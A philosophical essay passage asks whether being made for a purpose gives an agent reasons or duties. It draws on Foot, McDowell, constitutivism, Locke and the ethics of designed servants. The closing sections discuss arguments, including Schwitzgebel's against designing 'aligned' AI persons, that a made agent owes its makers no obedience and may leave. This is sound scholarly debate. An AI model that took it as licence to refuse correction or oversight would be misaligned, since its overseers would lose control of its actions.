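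To conclude that the captain ought to stay aboard until his passengers are safe, we need another premise, that sea-captains ought to do this, and that premise already contains an "ought". If it means only that a *good* captain stays aboard, it follows only that this man will be a bad captain if he leaves. If it means that captains have most reason to stay, we are assuming that the role has authority over whoever occupies it. That may be plausible for someone who applied for the job and took the passengers' money, but less so for a fisherman whom pirates have kidnapped and put in command.

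MacIntyre expected the complaint that Prior's conclusion has no real content, and he answered it with examples that do have content. One was the inaccurate watch. Another was a farmer who gets better yields than anyone in the district and whose cows win all the prizes, from which we can infer that he is a good farmer. The captain example gave MacIntyre an "ought" without any content. The farmer is a better example because we know from the word "farmer" what to look for, but "he is a good farmer" contains no "ought". Step two needs only the content, but step three needs an "ought" as well.

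### Natural goodness

People created the jobs of farmer and sea captain, so it isn't surprising that these jobs come with standards. Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot looked for standards that apply to living things even though nobody gave them a job.

Thompson starts from sentences like those in nature documentaries, such as "The bobcat has four legs" or "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies." They describe how life goes for that kind of creature, which Thompson calls its *life form*. The bobcat sentence is true even though some bobcats have lost a leg, and the mayfly sentence could be true even if most mayflies died too young to breed. From the description of the bobcat, we can tell that a three-legged one is missing something.

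In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that only some of these descriptions supply a standard. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but if the patch makes no difference to how blue tits live, a bird without one is none the worse for it. The feature has to play some part in how members of the species stay alive or reproduce. A judgement about a deer would go like this:

- Deer protect themselves from predators by running away.
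- Running away is part of how deer stay alive.
- This deer's legs are too weak for it to run fast.
- So this deer has defective legs.

The conclusion is true even if the deer lives in a park without predators and dies of old age. It also doesn't depend on what anybody wants from deer. A hunter, for example, might prefer slow ones. A selection account would imply something similar, but Foot is describing how deer live, not which of their ancestors' traits natural selection favoured. Korsgaard finds a related idea in Aristotle, who thinks we can regard a living thing as having a function even though nobody made it for a purpose. Its function is to keep its own form going by feeding and reproducing.

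Foot thinks moral judgements about human beings have the same structure as the judgement about the deer. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats the meat but never joins the hunt. Human beings can't live well without relying on one another's word, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him. Step three covers John McDowell's question of whether a wolf that could reason would have any reason to join the hunt.

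But some typical traits are cruel. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males fathered, which makes the lionesses ready to mate again sooner. Killing cubs is part of how male lions reproduce, so by the reasoning we applied to the deer, a newcomer who leaves the cubs alone is a defective lion.

Perhaps we should accept this. Nobody holds lions morally responsible, and "defective" means only that he falls short as a lion. But suppose anthropologists found that human groups had nearly always survived partly by raiding their neighbours. Would someone who refused to raid be a defective human being?

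Foot's defenders can reply that human beings live by working out how to live. If so, a description of the human life form has to include what people can see reason to do, and we can't get that description from a record of what they have mostly done. This is probably the best reply available, but her defenders still need a reason to leave raiding out of the description. If the reason is that raiding is wrong, they need a moral standard before they can describe the life form. If the reason is that raiding doesn't help people survive, they have to include it wherever it does.

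Like function-relative morality, this account gives different standards to different kinds of creature. But it applies only to kinds that have a way of life, and a chess set that has just come to life doesn't have one yet.

### Do artefacts have norms of their own?

So any standard for the knight probably has to come from what people made it for. Some philosophers of technology think such standards apply to artefacts themselves, while others think that calling something "a good drill" is really a way of talking about the reasons of people who use drills.

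Franssen explains both praise and malfunction in terms of users' reasons. The features of a good drill are a reason to choose it for anyone who wants to drill a hole and can use the drill. Artefacts themselves don't act for reasons, so when someone says that a drill ought to work, Franssen takes her to mean that she is entitled to expect it to, because either the evidence suggests it will or somebody promised her it would.

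Vaesen thinks that norms can apply to the artefact as well. One of his examples is a machine designed to add numbers. If it is to count as an adder, it ought to produce eleven when someone enters seven and four. He thinks we apply the same sort of "ought" to people. If someone is to count as rational, she ought to act in certain ways given what she believes and wants. In both cases we make sense of behaviour by comparing it with an ideal, such as a machine that works properly or a person who reasons well.

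The two cases have the same form, but an "ought" that begins "if it is to count as an adder" gives no reason why anything should count as an adder. Vaesen claims little for these norms. He thinks that talking about them helps us understand engineering, and that we can decide later whether they are genuinely normative.

De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, asks where the norm could come from if we look only at how an artefact works. He considers Newcomen's steam engine, an early engine that drove water pumps. We could describe its boiler, piston and beam in as much detail as we liked, and this would show only that it *can* drive a pump. Someone could also use it to tear things apart, just as a rock star can use an electric guitar to smash loudspeakers. Nothing in the mechanism makes one of these uses the proper one. De Ridder's answer is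 that competent designers made the engine for pumping and told people so. (If the designer isn't competent, his intentions may count for nothing. A madman who builds a spacecraft out of matchsticks hasn't built a spacecraft.)

Another of his examples shows what this adds. Suppose your car has started every morning for a year, and the sound has put your child to sleep each time. One day it does neither. Past experience gave you equally good reason to expect both, but you have a much stronger claim that the car ought to have started. Competent people designed it to start, and you have a right to rely on them, which the law may enforce. This convincingly explains why we complain about some failures and are merely surprised by others. It also means that the driver's complaint is against the manufacturer, not the car.

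Burelli argues that the standard doesn't depend on anyone's complaints or on morality. Hitler's heart was a good heart if it pumped his blood well, whatever we might wish it had done. Franssen agrees on this point, remarking that a knife's quality has nothing to do with whether you may kill your neighbour with it.

Burelli argues that the functional standard can conflict with morality. If an assassin's function is to kill people on demand, and killing for money is wrong, then a good assassin can't be a good person. He thinks morality obviously wins in this case and there shouldn't be any assassins. If morality forbids harming anyone, a good soldier can't be a good person either, but a country may not survive without soldiers who fight well. Burelli suggests that in such cases the functional standard may take priority over the moral one.

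His examples show that the two standards are independent, but not that a functional standard can override a moral one. The rule against harming people competes with the country's need to survive, which we could weigh without mentioning what soldiers are for. Burelli himself says that Germany had many good soldiers in the Second World War, although its cause was repugnant. Those soldiers met the functional standard as fully as good soldiers on the other side did, but meeting it gave them no comparable justification for fighting.

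If Franssen is right, calling the living knight a bad chess piece gives the player a reason to use a different piece. If De Ridder is right, it may give her a reason to return the set to the shop. On Vaesen's account, the standard applies to the knight itself, which ought to move if it is to count as a working chess piece, though it may not want to be one.

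## Step three: whether the standard gives the agent a reason

Suppose step two succeeds, and the living knight falls short of the standard for chess pieces. When the player explains this, the knight agrees with all of it but stays where it is. It wants to know why it should be a good chess piece, and repeating that it is a bad one doesn't answer that question.

This *authority objection* applies to more familiar creatures too. In an interview with Voorhoeve, *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Philippa Foot said that a person with fewer than thirty-two teeth has an imperfection, though she admitted that this wasn't her best example, because people can chew well enough without the full set. Still, the example shows that someone can fall short of a standard without having a reason to meet it. A woman with a small jaw who has her wisdom teeth taken out falls short of the human standard, yet she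 had a good reason to have them out and has none to want them back. A defender of step three has to explain why an agent's function gives it a reason when the standard for teeth gives her none.

### The tennis player and the liar

In *Lecture on Ethics*, Wittgenstein (1965) imagines that someone watches him play tennis and tells him that he plays pretty badly. Wittgenstein answers that he knows, but doesn't want to play any better. The other man can only say that in that case it's all right. Wittgenstein then imagines that he has told somebody a preposterous lie. The man tells him he is behaving like a beast, and Wittgenstein answers that he knows, but doesn't want to behave any better. This time the man will reply, "Well, you ought to want to behave better."

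Wittgenstein calls the judgement about tennis *relative* and the judgement about the lie *absolute*. A relative judgement says that something meets a standard fixed in advance, and he thinks it is really a statement of fact. Calling a man a good runner means that he runs a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes. Similarly, a good chair serves a purpose that somebody had already chosen. "Good chess piece" seems to be the same kind of judgement. If it is, the knight can give the tennis player's answer, and the chess player has to accept it.

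A surgeon who knows she is operating badly can't excuse herself by saying she doesn't want to operate any better, as the tennis player can about his game. A function-relativist might say that his excuse works only because tennis is a hobby. But both activities have a standard of doing them well, so the standard can't explain the difference. The surgeon has a reason to do better because her patient could be harmed. A promise to partner a friend in Saturday's final would give the tennis player a reason too.

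Wittgenstein didn't think that facts could support the judgement about the liar either. He imagines a book containing every fact about the world, including everyone's states of mind, and says that it wouldn't contain or imply a single ethical judgement. He says that no state of affairs has "the coercive power of an absolute judge". This doesn't help a function-relativist. She holds that the knight acts wrongly, which is the same sort of judgement the man makes about the liar, and she hopes to derive it from a fact about what knights are for.

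### Etiquette

Relative standards still apply to people who don't care about them. The tennis player's serve is still bad. Similarly, if etiquette requires dinner guests to wait for the host before they eat, a guest who starts early has broken the rule even if he despises etiquette.

The rule is a *formal norm*, a standard that people can meet or break whether or not anyone has a reason to follow it. The dress code of a secret society is another. Someone can break a formal norm and still do exactly what they had most reason to do, as when the guest is diabetic and needs to eat at once. The authoritative ought, by contrast, settles what there is most reason to do. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) describes the rules of chess as supplying an ought-according-to-the-norms-of-chess, whereas the oughts of morality and rationality seem to apply without any such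 qualification.

In 1972 Foot questioned whether morality was entitled to this special treatment. She argued that a person can recognise what morality requires and have no reason to do it, just as he can with etiquette. Her argument relied on the view that a person's reasons depend on his desires. She later gave up that view, and told Voorhoeve that she had been brash to say it.

Her comparison is a problem for step three whether or not she was right about morality. If even the rule against cruelty gives a person a reason only when he has a suitable desire, the same is surely true of the standard for a good chess piece, and a knight that wants to live won't have that desire. If morality does give people reasons whatever they desire, a function-relativist still has to show that functional standards are like morality in this respect, rather than like etiquette.

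She might reply that the authoritative ought is a muddle. *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (Clewell, 2011) explains that Elizabeth Anscombe argued that "ought" had no special moral sense for Aristotle. Machinery ought to have oil because it runs badly without it, and a human being ought to have certain habits for much the same reason. The idea of a law-like obligation came later, from belief in divine law. On this view, the knight is looking for something extra that never existed.

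Anscombe may be right about the history, but as Clewell points out, the sentence about oil guides only people who want the machine to keep running, so this "ought" doesn't guide a knight that doesn't want to play. The knight can also ask its question without using the word "ought". It will either step forward or stay put, and it can ask what reasons there are to step forward.

### The wolf that learns to reason

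John McDowell raised the same difficulty for living things in his 1995 essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism*. On Foot's account, a wolf that never joins the hunt is defective, even if, as Levy (2009) notes, it doesn't suffer from its fault. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should hunt. It has always joined in because that is what wolves do, but now it can think of alternatives, such as lying in the grass while the others chase the elk and turning up when they have caught it.

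It doesn't follow from "wolves hunt in packs" that this particular wolf hunts, let alone that it has a reason to, because the sentence allows for exceptions, as Thompson's sentence about the bobcat does. McDowell calls this the "logical impotence" of such sentences. In a passage that Clewell quotes, McDowell concludes that reason allows an agent to "step back from anything that might be a candidate" for grounding what reason requires.

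The other wolves could give a better answer, which is that they would all starve if every wolf lay in the grass. This may well move a wolf that minds starving, but suppose that eleven wolves catch as many elk as twelve. The pack can still complain that it isn't fair for one wolf to eat what the rest have worked for, and that seems to be a good reason to join the hunt. But this reason doesn't depend on the wolf being defective, because a stray dog that could reason and shared the meat every night would have the same reason.

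The wolf in McDowell's example can step back from the hunt and ask for a reason to join, but that doesn't show there isn't one. It may reflect and conclude that it ought to join. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, argues that McDowell's objections clarify what we can defensibly take from Foot's view but don't justify rejecting it. That seems fair. Facts about how wolves live can help a thinking wolf see what depends on the hunt, but the wolf must still decide for itself whether to join.

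A function-relativist also can't avoid the problem by limiting the view to agents that don't ask such questions. Bees never wonder why they should fetch nectar, but nobody thinks a lazy bee is doing wrong. Moral duties seem to belong to creatures that can consider what to do, and any such creature can ask what the wolf asks.

### Wicked functions

Some functions are horrible. Imagine a blacksmith who makes a thumbscrew, a small vice for crushing a prisoner's thumbs. It meets its functional standard perfectly because it tightens evenly, never jams, and hurts a great deal without making the prisoner faint.

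Suppose the thumbscrew came alive and could choose whether to tighten or jam. If a function always gives an agent a reason to perform it, the thumbscrew has a reason to crush thumbs. If step four also holds, it morally ought to crush them, and it acts wrongly if it jams out of pity for the prisoner.

A function-relativist could accept that the merciful thumbscrew has done wrong. She might say that her view is about what is right for thumbscrews, and that we are judging them by human standards. This is consistent but very hard to believe. Most people will be more confident that the thumbscrew has done nothing wrong than of any step in the argument.

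She could say instead that only decent functions give reasons. Foot might have had some sympathy with this. She told Voorhoeve that helping Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, to go on enjoying their crimes would not have benefited them, because the idea of benefiting someone excludes the pursuit of evil. Perhaps a thumbscrew doesn't benefit from working well either. But to exclude wicked functions we have to be able to recognise them, and we can't do that by asking how well an agent performs them.

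Restricting the view to decent functions also means that an agent's function explains very little about its reasons. A living splint has an excellent reason to hold still, since otherwise the broken leg it supports will set crooked. But if the hikers had no splint and tied a living ruler to the leg, the ruler would have the same reason to hold still, even though it was made for measuring. In both cases the reason comes from what would happen to the leg.

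A more modest reply is that the thumbscrew does have a reason to tighten, but the prisoner's pain easily outweighs it. This is harder to refute, because an outweighed reason can be difficult to detect, though it usually leaves some trace. If you miss lunch with a friend because you are driving a neighbour to hospital, you are right to miss it, but you should still ring your friend. A thumbscrew that jams owes the torturer nothing similar. Perhaps only promises leave traces of that sort, so this isn't a proof. But the defender needs a case where the function makes a difference even after we set aside the good it does, the agent's own wishes, and anything the agent owes to someone through consent or gratitude, and such a case is hard to think of.

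### Aims that belong to acting

The best defence of step three is to look for a standard that an agent can't step back from. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains why such a standard would be valuable. We can ask why we should follow any norm, and the answer seems to need another norm, which we can question in the same way. Constitutivists hope to end this regress. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes *constitutivism* as a family of views meant to ground normativity in the norms, standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency.

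A *constitutive aim* is one that you must have in order to count as doing a thing at all. Two people who push chess pieces about to make a pretty pattern aren't playing chess badly. They aren't playing chess, because neither is trying to checkmate the other. Constitutivists think that acting has an aim of this kind, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There is an aim that belongs to acting as such. A creature without it moves about but doesn't act.
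2. An aim brings a standard with it, because one can achieve it or fail to.
3. So the standard applies to everyone who acts, whatever else they want.
4. Anyone who asks for a reason to meet the standard is working out what to do, and so already has the aim.
5. So the standard needs no further norm behind it. Its authority comes from what it is to be an agent.

Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, which means roughly that people try to do what makes sense to them. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets what she came for will usually stop until she remembers. She could open a cupboard at random, but she wouldn't know what she was doing.

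For Korsgaard, action is *self-constitution*. By choosing what to do, a person makes herself into a single agent rather than a place where impulses happen. She thinks we have no alternative, because even deciding not to act is something we do. She also hopes to derive morality from the nature of action. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, breaks her argument into premises. When you act for an end, you must take it to be worth choosing. You can't have found this value in the end itself, so you must think that your choosing it gives it value. If your choices give value to your ends, you have to grant that other people's choices give value to theirs.

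Fyfe illustrates the conclusion with Mike, a well-off IT worker who gets a free haircut by telling a nearly bankrupt barber that he is a firefighter. Mike treats his own choice to save money as valuable but deceives the barber, who has his own choices to make about money. Fyfe sides with Korsgaard, but he thinks that the last premise is the most doubtful and that without it the argument leaves us with something like Sartre's existentialism. Mike would then have to value his own choices but would not have to value the barber's.

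The doubt is serious. A father who treats his daughter's birthday as a reason to bake a cake has to admit that other parents have the same sort of reason to bake for *their* children, but he doesn't have to bake for all of them. Similarly, Mike could admit that the barber has reason to care about the barber's plans and still ask why Mike should care about them.

### The shmagent

The philosopher David Enoch attacked constitutivism in his 2006 article *Agency, Shmagency*. He allows, for the sake of argument, that acting has a constitutive aim and that a standard follows from it. But he denies that the standard gives anyone a reason, and he uses chess to explain why.

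Checkmate is the constitutive aim of chess, so a chess move can be correct or incorrect. Whether you ought to make the correct move depends on whether you have any reason to be playing, and knowing chess doesn't tell you that. In Silverstein's illustration, advancing the rook may be the correct move even though the building is about to collapse and you should leave instead.

Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a *shmagent*, a creature very like an agent except that it lacks the constitutive aim. The constitutivist tells it that it can't perform actions without this aim. The shmagent replies that it doesn't mind. It will perform *shmactions*, which are very like actions but lack the aim, and it asks why it should prefer actions. If Enoch is right, the constitutivist has shown only that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to meet the standard for agents.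 Something else has to supply the reason to be an agent, so constitutivism can't explain where all reasons come from.

Finding a wider activity wouldn't help. Ferrero considers an "uberagency" that includes both agents and shmagents, and points out that we could then imagine somebody indifferent to uberagency.

### Whether anyone can leave

Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess. It covers more than any other activity, because playing chess, giving up chess and choosing to play tennis instead are all exercises of agency. It is also *closed*. You can consider whether to play chess without playing it, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Ferrero accepts that people stop being agents when they fall asleep or die, and that someone may decide to take a sleeping pill. But a person deciding whether to take the pill is weighing reasons, so she is still an agent.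 Likewise, a shmagent who argues with philosophers and asks for a reason is already taking part in the activity it claims not to care about.

Velleman answers that Enoch's question could mean two things, depending on who asks it. It might come from an agent choosing whether to remain one, or from a creature that isn't an agent and is doing something that only resembles choosing, which Velleman calls making an "autonomish shmoice".

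Silverstein builds on this distinction, but he thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, since people escape it every night by going to sleep. You do have to act in order to leave agency on purpose, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as Silverstein can leave his office even though he has to start inside it. He adds, following Enoch, that it isn't clear how being inescapable would give agency any authority. If you are falling from a great height and can't stop, there is no point in asking whether you should be falling.

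He rests his own reply on the claim that only agents can have reasons. An agent can sensibly ask whether to have a third martini, or whether to throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. These are questions about whether to stop being an agent, for a while or for good, and the standard for agents settles them. The standard isn't discredited if the answer is sometimes yes. If the aim of all action were pleasure, for example, it might be best by that standard to stop pursuing pleasure for an evening, because people who think too hard about getting it often get less of it.

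He thinks the other version of the question makes no sense, because a creature that can't act for reasons can't have a reason to become an agent, just as nobody wakes up for a reason. In his view, squirrels do nothing for reasons, so there is no point asking what reasons they have. If we said that rocks perform "ractions", that wouldn't show there are reasons for raction, and he thinks the same is true of Enoch's "shmactions". *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also concludes that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

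On these replies, the shmagent is an agent if it is really asking for reasons, and nobody owes it an answer if it isn't. That seems to deal with the shmagent, but an ordinary agent can make the same complaint. She can admit that she has the constitutive aim and couldn't act without it, and still ask why having an aim should make it worth pursuing. A man who compulsively checks that he has locked his front door also has an aim he can't get rid of, and it gives him no good reason to check again. The constitutivist will say that this man can at least see his compulsion from outside, as nobody can see the aim of agency. That explains why we never find ourselves without the aim, but not why achieving it matters.

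Silverstein answers that to be a reason for action just *is* to be related in the right way to the aim of agency. If that is true, the agent's question has an answer, just as "Why is water H₂O?" does. He reports that Enoch himself came to accept that there might be an explanation of this kind. So the dispute depends on whether this account of reasons is correct, and we can't settle that with stories about shmagents.

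The reasons constitutivism gives us pose a worse problem for it than the shmagent does. Kieran Setiya argues that the aims constitutivists propose are too thin to answer questions about what to do. A torturer can make perfect sense to himself. He knows what he wants and how to get it, and he may feel that his actions fit together. Silverstein treats this as a separate objection, which he answers elsewhere. Unless there is a good answer to it, constitutivism may show that anyone who acts has reason to be coherent and to take the means to her ends, but not that she has reason to be kind.

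### One aim for every agent

Even if constitutivism succeeded, it wouldn't support step three. Constitutivists base a standard's authority on an aim that nobody can act without. The knight, the player, the captain and the guard dog who became a greeter (if dogs are agents at all) would all share that aim, so it supports one standard for all of them. Fyfe presents this as the attraction of the approach, because a morality that follows from agency applies to every agent, whatever her circumstances or interests, but function-relativists deny that any such morality exists.

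She needs the standard of a good *chess piece* to have authority, but being a chess piece isn't part of acting. Silverstein draws this contrast himself when he says that someone can stop playing chess and still sensibly wonder what she has reason to do. The knight could also leave the board and still wonder what it has reason to do.

Suppose each kind of agent has a constitutive aim of its own, so that a chess knight can't act at all without aiming to play its part in the game. If our knight is acting when it refuses to move, then a chess knight can act without that aim, which contradicts the supposition. If it isn't acting, it has only stopped working, and we can hardly accuse it of acting wrongly.

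In an intermediate case, a knight might always try to play its part but sometimes misjudge how, just as people trying to win at chess still blunder. That knight could make a mistake by its own standard, and would be glad if someone corrected it. But our knight understands the sacrifice and won't make it. The fallible knight's reason to move would also come from its own goal, which happens to match the carver's purpose. A paperweight with the same fixed goal would have the same reason to get onto the board.

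### Foot's later answer

Foot spent decades on the question of why anyone should do what morality requires, and in *Natural Goodness* she gave a new answer. She told Voorhoeve that her friend Warren Quinn had led her to it. Philosophers usually started with a theory of rationality, such as that it is rational to satisfy your desires as fully as you can, and then tried to prove that even a great sacrifice could be rational. In her view, none of them succeeded. Quinn asked what would be so important about being rational if it could be rational to do despicable things. Foot concluded that philosophers had been working in the wrong direction, and that a theory of rationality has to pass the test of morality.

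Foot made practical rationality a part of natural goodness. Human beings need to reason well about what to do, much as deer need to be fast, and reasoning well includes seeing that a promise, or another person's distress, is a reason. Suppose someone admits that he is defective in this respect and asks why he should mind. Foot thinks he is asking why he should do what is rational, and that no further reason can be given for doing so.

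Voorhoeve objected, asking what good it does to call a cool, calculating man irrational if he cares nothing for morality and never will. Foot agreed that "irrational" might not be the right word, but insisted that the man was failing to act on something that is a reason. Then she asked about a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years, or who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker was missing something he ought to recognise. If so, a person can have reasons that don't depend on what he now cares about. Foot challenged Voorhoeve to explain why prudence should be part of rationality if justice and charity aren't.

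This is a strong argument against the view that only present desires give reasons, which was the view behind her comparison with etiquette. But her challenge could be answered by a theory on which reasons come from all the desires of a lifetime. The smoker will care about his own cough when he is forty, whereas the calculating man will never care about the people he cheats, so the theory would give the smoker a reason to be prudent without giving the calculating man a reason to be just. Its defenders would then have to explain why a desire the smoker doesn't have yet should give him a reason today, when the desires his neighbours already have don't.

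Foot's answer is less successful with McDowell's wolf. She could say that good reasoning, for a reasoning wolf, includes counting the needs of the pack, so a wolf that ignores them reasons badly. But the wolf might ask why it should reason as a good wolf does. Foot is surely right that such questions have to stop somewhere, because the wolf must reason in some way even to ask them, but they needn't stop at the standard for wolves. A thoughtful wolf might decide that counting the needs of others is good reasoning for wolves and everyone else.

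Foot's reply to the authority objection is the one a function-relativist would most like to borrow. It allows the kind of creature an agent is to settle what counts as reasoning well, so perhaps what an agent is *for* could settle it too. A good knight would then see the coming checkmate as a reason to move, and a good thumbscrew would see a thumb as a reason to tighten. But Quinn's question applies to the thumbscrew. What would be so important about its being rational, if being rational meant doing that? If the function-relativist dismisses the question, she gives up Foot's argument for bringing practical rationality under natural goodness. If she takes it seriously, she is judging the thumbscrew by a standard of decency that didn't come from its function.

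## Whether being made for something creates a duty to do it

A chess piece, unlike a heart, has a maker. The standard for good chess pieces gave the knight no reason to move, but people have duties to those who have done them a favour and to those they have made a promise to. Perhaps the knight has a reason to move because it owes a similar duty to its carver.

Suppose two sisters have a brother who needs a bone marrow transplant, and either could be his donor. Their parents had the elder by accident and the younger because they hoped she would be a match. If being made for something creates a duty to do it, the younger has a duty to donate that the elder doesn't have, which is hard to believe. Both have a strong reason to help because their brother is ill, and the elder couldn't excuse herself by saying that her birth was unplanned.

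Anyone who thinks the younger sister owes more has to explain why. They could argue that makers own what they make, or that an agent made for a purpose owes its maker gratitude, has accepted its role, or wants to do what it was made for.

### The paper-knife

In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre describes a craftsman who has an idea of a paper-knife, including what it is for, before he makes it. People who believe in a creator think of God as a similar craftsman, who had an idea of human beings before making them. Sartre didn't believe in God, so he denied that human beings have a function.

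This suggests that a maker would have settled the matter. But a woman who discovered what God had made her for would still have to decide whether to go along with it, which a paper-knife never has to do. Sartre seems to have seen this, since he says near the end of the lecture that God's existence would make no difference. Petersen makes a related point about moral standing in *Designing People to Serve*. If traditional creationism turned out to be true, we would still be people despite having an outside designer.

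The philosopher Kurt Baier thought it was insulting to ask a person what he is for. In a 1957 lecture, he imagined asking this of a man in livery at a garden party, and said the question would treat the man as a gadget or a slave. A guest could ask what the man does, which is serve drinks, without insulting him. An insulting description may still be true, so Baier's remark doesn't prove that people aren't for anything. But the man ought to serve the drinks because he agreed to and the host is paying him, and he wouldn't have that reason if the host had bred him for garden parties instead.

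### People bred for food

Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick both imagined humans whose purpose was to feed other beings. In *The Absurd* (1971), Nagel supposes we learn that breeders developed the human race for creatures who like the taste of human flesh. He thinks this wouldn't give our lives meaning, because we still wouldn't know what was important about the creatures' lives, and even if our role as food mattered to them, it isn't clear why it should matter to us. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick says that feeding passing space travellers wouldn't satisfy our hopes for a cosmic role, even if the travellers enjoyed eating us.

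Nagel and Nozick were writing about meaning, which differs from duty, since someone can find jury service meaningless and still have a duty to turn up. But the example also applies to duty. These people have as clear a function as any agent could have, because the breeders' intentions, generations of selection and regular use all point to the same one. A function-relativist who limits her view to agents whose function is the same on every account has to include them. Yet a man who escaped over the fence would do nothing wrong and would owe the breeders no apology.

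She may reply that the breeders are wicked and that a decent maker would be different, but then she needs to explain what claim a decent maker has on what it makes.

### Ownership

John Locke thought that at least one maker owns what he makes. In section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that human beings are the workmanship of an all-powerful and infinitely wise maker, who sent them into the world on his business. They are therefore his property, and it is for him, not for one another, to decide how long they last. His argument goes roughly like this:

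1. A maker owns what he makes.
2. God made human beings, so God owns them.
3. What belongs to somebody ought to serve its owner's purposes.
4. God's purpose is that human beings should live.
5. So they ought to preserve themselves and, as far as they can, one another.

Locke wanted this argument to prevent people from ruling one another as property, but its first premise seems to allow it, because parents make children. Robert Filmer, whom Locke was arguing against, held that fathers have absolute power over the children they beget. Locke replied in the *First Treatise* that a father doesn't really make his child, because he doesn't know how the parts work or how to put them together, and he probably wasn't thinking about making a child when he conceived it.

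This argument rules out ownership by fathers, but not by someone who does know how to make a person. On Locke's account, an engineer who designed every part of an artificial person would own it, while an engineer who trained one without understanding how it worked would be more like the father. It would be odd if a person's freedom depended on how well the engineers understood him.

The third premise is worse. Owning a thing normally gives duties to other people, not to the thing. If a woman owns a bicycle, her neighbours ought not to take it, but the bicycle owes her nothing. Similarly, the carver's ownership of the knight explains why a thief would wrong him by pocketing it, but not why the knight would wrong him by staying on its square. To explain that, we would have to suppose that one person can belong to another and therefore owe him obedience. Slaveholders supposed this, but the people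 who escaped from them did nothing wrong.

A defender of Locke could say that God is a special case, since he is wise and good and wouldn't give us a pointless task. That may be an excellent reason to obey God, but it rests on his wisdom and goodness, and we would have the same reason to obey an equally wise and good being who hadn't made us.

Someone can approve of making servants without thinking that anyone owns them. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots with human-level intelligence that want to do our chores, but he is strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. He suggests that a family could pay for such a robot to come into existence, much as they might pay an obstetrician to help deliver a baby. If the robot later decided to leave, it would be free to go, and the family couldn't reasonably charge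 it for any money they had lost.

### Gratitude

The knight may not belong to the carver, but it would not exist without him. Perhaps it owes him something for that, and doing what he made it to do is a fair way to meet that obligation.

But before the carver started work, there was no knight for him to do a favour. Petersen uses a similar point to defend the makers of designed servants. A robot that loves laundry can't complain that they should have made it love sculpture instead, because a robot that loved sculpture would have been a different robot. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers the more general view that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. If that is right, makers can neither harm an agent nor do it a favour just by creating it. Makers who want thanks have to accept that existence can be good for an agent, and therefore that a miserable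 existence could give it grounds for complaint.

Even if existence is a benefit, whoever gives it doesn't get to decide what the recipient owes in return. If a stranger pulls you out of a river, you owe him thanks, and probably some help if he ever needs it. But if he saved you because he wanted someone to mow his lawn, you don't have a duty to mow it for the rest of your life.

Bales borrows a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. He agrees with Kavka that this would be wrong, even if the child was better off as a slave than not existing. It also seems clear that the child wouldn't owe the couple its labour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick says that a person, once he exists, has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. If Nozick is right, the couple can't defend themselves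 by saying that they had the child for this purpose.

The best case for gratitude to makers comes from what they do afterwards. Parents who had a daughter for a practical reason may still sit up with her when she is ill and drive her to swimming lessons for ten years, and she may owe them a great deal for it. But the younger sister in the transplant case owes her parents no more for this care than the elder does, and she would owe adoptive parents just as much. An agent whose maker had nothing more to do with it would owe more to someone who helped it later.

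### Accepting a role

Agreement is a much better source of duties than being made for something. It explains why a captain's duties seem to bind someone who applied for the job but not a fisherman who was kidnapped and forced into it. If a chess knight promised to play in tomorrow's game, it would have a reason to turn up, though perhaps not a reason to die. But a thimble standing in for a lost knight would have the same reason if it made the same promise, even though nobody made it for chess.

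The agreement also has to be real. Petersen compares a designed servant with a human dishwasher who has thought about it, doesn't mind the work and takes the job. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, replies that this comparison leaves out the dishwasher's past. He and Mara Garza had argued earlier that the dishwasher had, or ought to have had, a long childhood in which to try out different values and reject those of her parents. A robot that is already eager to wash dishes when it is switched on has had no such chance.

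Schwitzgebel's example of a good working life is Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s. Cam likes the job, enjoys chatting with professors, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel has no objection to a robot that chose such a life for similar reasons, but that robot would be our equal and would leave if the conditions became bad. Taking the job obliges Cam to clear the tables on Monday, but it doesn't oblige him to clear them for the rest of his life, as being made for the job might.

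A function-relativist could reply that some roles come with duties nobody agreed to. For example, a son may have to look after his elderly father. This is a good reply, because agreement isn't the only source of duties. But what the son owes doesn't depend on why his parents had him. If they wanted someone to take over the dairy farm, he may owe his father regular visits and help with the stairs without having to run the farm. The relationship also gives the parents duties. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who make AI persons might have a special duty to care about their welfare, for the same reason parents do.

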